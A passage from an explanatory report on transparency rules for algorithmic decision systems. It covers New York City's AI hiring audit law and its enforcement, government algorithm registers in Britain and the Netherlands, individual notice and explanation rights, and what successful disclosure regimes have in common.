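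Missing data can also make a tool look fairer than it is. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women pass, so the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.84. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and 15 of them passed. If they were all women, the true pass rate for women is 57 out of 150, or 38%, and the ratio falls to 0.76. Gerchick and colleagues found that, because of missing data, the true ratio could be below 0.8 in many of the published audits that reported a higher one.

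### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints. Of the state auditors' test calls to the city's information line, 75% never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

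DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that posted audits and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Few complaints arrived, as the theory of fire alarms would predict for a harm that applicants cannot see. The department took the low number of complaints as a reason to doubt that violations were widespread.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection fully accepted ten of the State Comptroller's 13 recommendations on enforcing Local Law 144 and partly accepted another. But it refused to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner,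 a larger budget and a new data analysis division, and lists decisions by algorithms among the department's priorities.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that the law had led some employers to avoid the tools altogether, even without enforcement. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because no law makes employers publish the same ratios for human recruiters, who may be more biased or less biased than the tools.

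### Registers of government algorithms

A public register is meant to tell people which systems are in use, because they cannot question a system they have never heard of. In 2021 the British government created a standard form for describing algorithms, and in February 2024 it made the form compulsory for central departments. By January 2025 the public register held only 33 records, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised the low number.

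The Netherlands opened a national register in December 2022, after the childcare benefits scandal. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their use of AI, and they reported 433 systems. Citizens could find only 5% of these, about 22, in the register, though some of the others were still experiments.

In August 2026, the state comptroller reported that New York City still had no complete inventory of the AI tools its agencies use and no formal process for public concerns about them, according to City & State (2026).

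There is even less evidence about who uses the registers. A typical entry describes a system's purpose and data but rarely gives an error rate, so readers can't judge how well the system works or compare it with others. Someone whose benefit has stopped would also have to know that the register exists and guess which entry applies. Registers are more useful to journalists and researchers, who can request further documents once they know a system's name.

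### Telling the person affected

People who are sent a notice don't have to search a website for it. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead found some evidence that direct delivery matters when they studied a Massachusetts rule that made water suppliers tell customers each year about contaminants and violations. Larger suppliers had to mail the report to every customer. This requirement reduced their violations by 30–44%, even though customers could do little except complain, since most had no other supplier.

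Several laws give people information about individual decisions or a way to challenge them. The table shows their status in early December 2026.

| Law | What the person gets | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US credit law | Specific reasons for a refusal | In force since the 1970s |
| EU data protection law | Human review of fully automated decisions with serious effects, and a chance to contest them | In force since 2018 |
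| New York City's Local Law 144 | Notice that hiring software will assess them | In force since July 2023 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Notice of fully automated decisions, human review and a chance to contest them | In force since February 2026 |
| California privacy rules | Notice before use, and an explanation on request | Compliance from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision | In practice, from December 2027 |

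Article 86 depends on the same postponed definition of high-risk systems as the duty to report serious incidents.

The European and British rights to human review apply only if software makes the whole decision. The EU's highest court widened the EU right in 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In 2025 it ruled that people can demand an understandable explanation of how a system used their data. But a benefits agency whose staff genuinely review each case can still fall outside these rules, even if software chose the case.

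Access to the underlying data can expose errors. In a 2013 study, the US Federal Trade Commission helped 1,001 people check their credit reports, and about a quarter found a mistake that might affect their score. Corrections moved 5% of all participants into a better risk category. Most people never check their reports, and these participants had help, so a right of access on its own would probably uncover fewer mistakes.

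In the invented example of the 40,000 small deductions, only four cases reached the public record. If all 40,000 people had received a letter about the deduction and the software behind it, and 1% had then got their cases on record, there would be 400. A charity or reporter would be much more likely to see a pattern in 400 cases than in four.

People need time to reply to a notice, and payments should continue while somebody reviews the case. Notices alone are not enough, since both MiDAS and Robodebt sent them.

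Notice helps least in hiring, where an applicant cannot compare her result with those of other applicants. In New York, she may also be unable to avoid the software, because employers don't have to offer another way to apply unless a different law requires it. A more useful notice would include the tool's latest impact ratios.

### What the successful rules have in common

| Rule or audit | Comparable numbers | Named operator | Audience able to act | Penalty for silence |
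|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine-safety filings | Yes | Yes | Investors | Yes |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Yes, though self-estimated | Yes | Investors, neighbours, regulators | Yes |
| Face-analysis audits | Yes | Yes | Customers, competitors, press | Not needed |
| SEC filings on AI risks | No | Yes | Investors | Weak |
| Local Law 144 | Yes, with gaps | Only those that post | Applicants, with few options | Weak in practice |
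| Algorithm registers | Rarely | Yes | Unclear | Weak or none |

Comparable numbers seem to matter most. A manager can dismiss a general warning about AI more easily than a figure showing that the company's product makes 20 times as many mistakes as a rival's. SEC filings discuss AI at length but contain few such figures. Investors who reacted to danger orders at mines would learn little from a statement that algorithms may be flawed.

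The face-analysis companies could not hide how their products performed, because outsiders had bought access and tested them. Independent testing can therefore replace a penalty for silence, but only if outsiders can use the system. Nobody can buy access to a benefits agency's fraud model, so a disclosure rule for systems like that needs inspectors and a fine larger than what the operator would lose by reporting honestly. The rule should also be harder to repeal than President Obama's order on strike casualties.

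Six cases are too few to prove that these features caused the improvements. The successful examples are famous because they succeeded, and similar rules may have failed unnoticed. Injuries and chemical releases are also easier to count than bias. Mine operators already had the figures when the SEC rule took effect, but many employers in New York do not know the sex or ethnicity of all their applicants.

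Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central repository that preserves old audits, which would make New York's figures easier to compare. The city could also require every large employer to file a return, even if only to declare that it uses no covered tool. Failing to file would then be a violation that anyone could see, and inspectors could check a random sample of the declarations.
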